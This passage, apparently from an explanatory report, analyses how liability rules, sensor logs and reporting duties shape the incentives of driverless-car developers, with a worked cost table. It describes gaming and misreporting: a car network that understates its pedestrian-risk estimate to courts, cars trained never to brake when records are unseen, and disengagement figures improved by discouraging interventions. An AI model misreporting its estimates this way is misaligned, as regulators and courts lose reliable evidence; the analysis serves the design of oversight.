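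Liability can make the developer pay for that person's injuries. Di and colleagues distinguish two main rules. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes harm pays for it. Under a *fault-based* rule, they pay only if they also failed to meet a standard of care. Suppose that a needless stop at the crossing costs the developer 1 in lost business, that failing to stop for a pedestrian causes harm worth 99 on average, and that the standard of care is to brake on medium and high readings. The table shows the developer's average cost per approach.

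| Liability rule | Never brake | Brake on high only | Brake on medium and high | Always brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, and every victim claims | 1.98 | 0.623 | 0.295 | 0.98 |
| Strict, but one victim in five claims | 0.396 | 0.148 | 0.216 | 0.98 |
| Fault-based, and the court sees the reading | 1.88 | 0.524 | 0.196 | 0.98 |
| Fault-based, and the court can't see the reading and assumes no fault | 0 | 0.029 | 0.196 | 0.98 |

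The right policy costs the developer least under strict liability if all victims claim, and under fault-based liability if records are good. If few victims claim, the developer's cheapest option is to train a car that brakes only on high readings. If the court can't see the reading and gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, the cheapest option is to train a car that never brakes. If the court instead assumed fault whenever the record was missing, the last row would have the same result as strict liability, and the developer would have a reason to keep records.

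The two rules that work give the developer different incentives to improve the sensor. In 10 of every 10,000 approaches, a pedestrian is present but the sensor reading is low, and the right policy is to drive on. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the resulting harm, so it gains from a sensor that would detect these pedestrians. Under the fault-based rule, the developer has met the standard and pays nothing, so it gains from a better sensor only if the standard also covers sensors.

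Strict liability can also keep driverless cars off the road, because it raises the price of a ride and some passengers will then drive themselves. By Waymo's figures, every million miles that shift from its cars to human drivers add about three injury crashes. Di and colleagues review models in which the liability regime affects both how safe manufacturers make their cars and how fast people adopt them. They also describe economist Steven Shavell's proposal that owners of driverless cars be strictly liable for every accident but pay the damages to the state. In theory this gives owners the right incentives for both precautions and miles driven, though Di and colleagues find the proposal somewhat unrealistic.

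Everything in the third row depends on what the car records. Di and colleagues call for logs of sensor inputs, actions and internal states, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. One such internal state is the car's own estimate of the chance of a pedestrian. If a court relies on that estimate, the developer gains from a network that outputs 0.9% when the true figure is 2.9%. One accident wouldn't expose this, but a regulator with logs from thousands of approaches could run the same calibration check as the engineers. An outside expert could also make a fresh estimate from raw sensor data, but not from a log of decisions alone.

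A taxi operator that buys cars from another company has a similar problem. It can tie payment to results such as collisions, which are rare and depend partly on luck, or pay for access to the records and check how the cars behave. Economists also recommend comparing agents that face the same conditions. Two fleets on the same streets share the weather, the roadworks and the habits of local drivers, so a difference between them is better evidence about the software than either fleet's crash rate alone.

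Reporting requirements also shape training, because a developer has most reason to improve the figures it must disclose. Knox and colleagues describe how California required companies to report every collision and the distance their test cars covered per *disengagement*, which is when the system switches off or the safety driver takes over. A company can improve the distance figure by telling its drivers to intervene less, but this may lead to more collisions, so the two measures are harder to manipulate when used together. Neither would count a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo's 11 autumn incidents are on record because its recall documents list them.

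A duty to report near misses would fill that gap, but it would create the same incentive that makes capability tests unreliable. If each reported incident brings a ban closer, the company does better by not looking for incidents or by defining them narrowly. Regulators can weaken this incentive by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident and by collecting evidence that the company doesn't control. For example, when the Waymo car tried to pass the highway patrol in November, police officers saw it and another driver filmed it.
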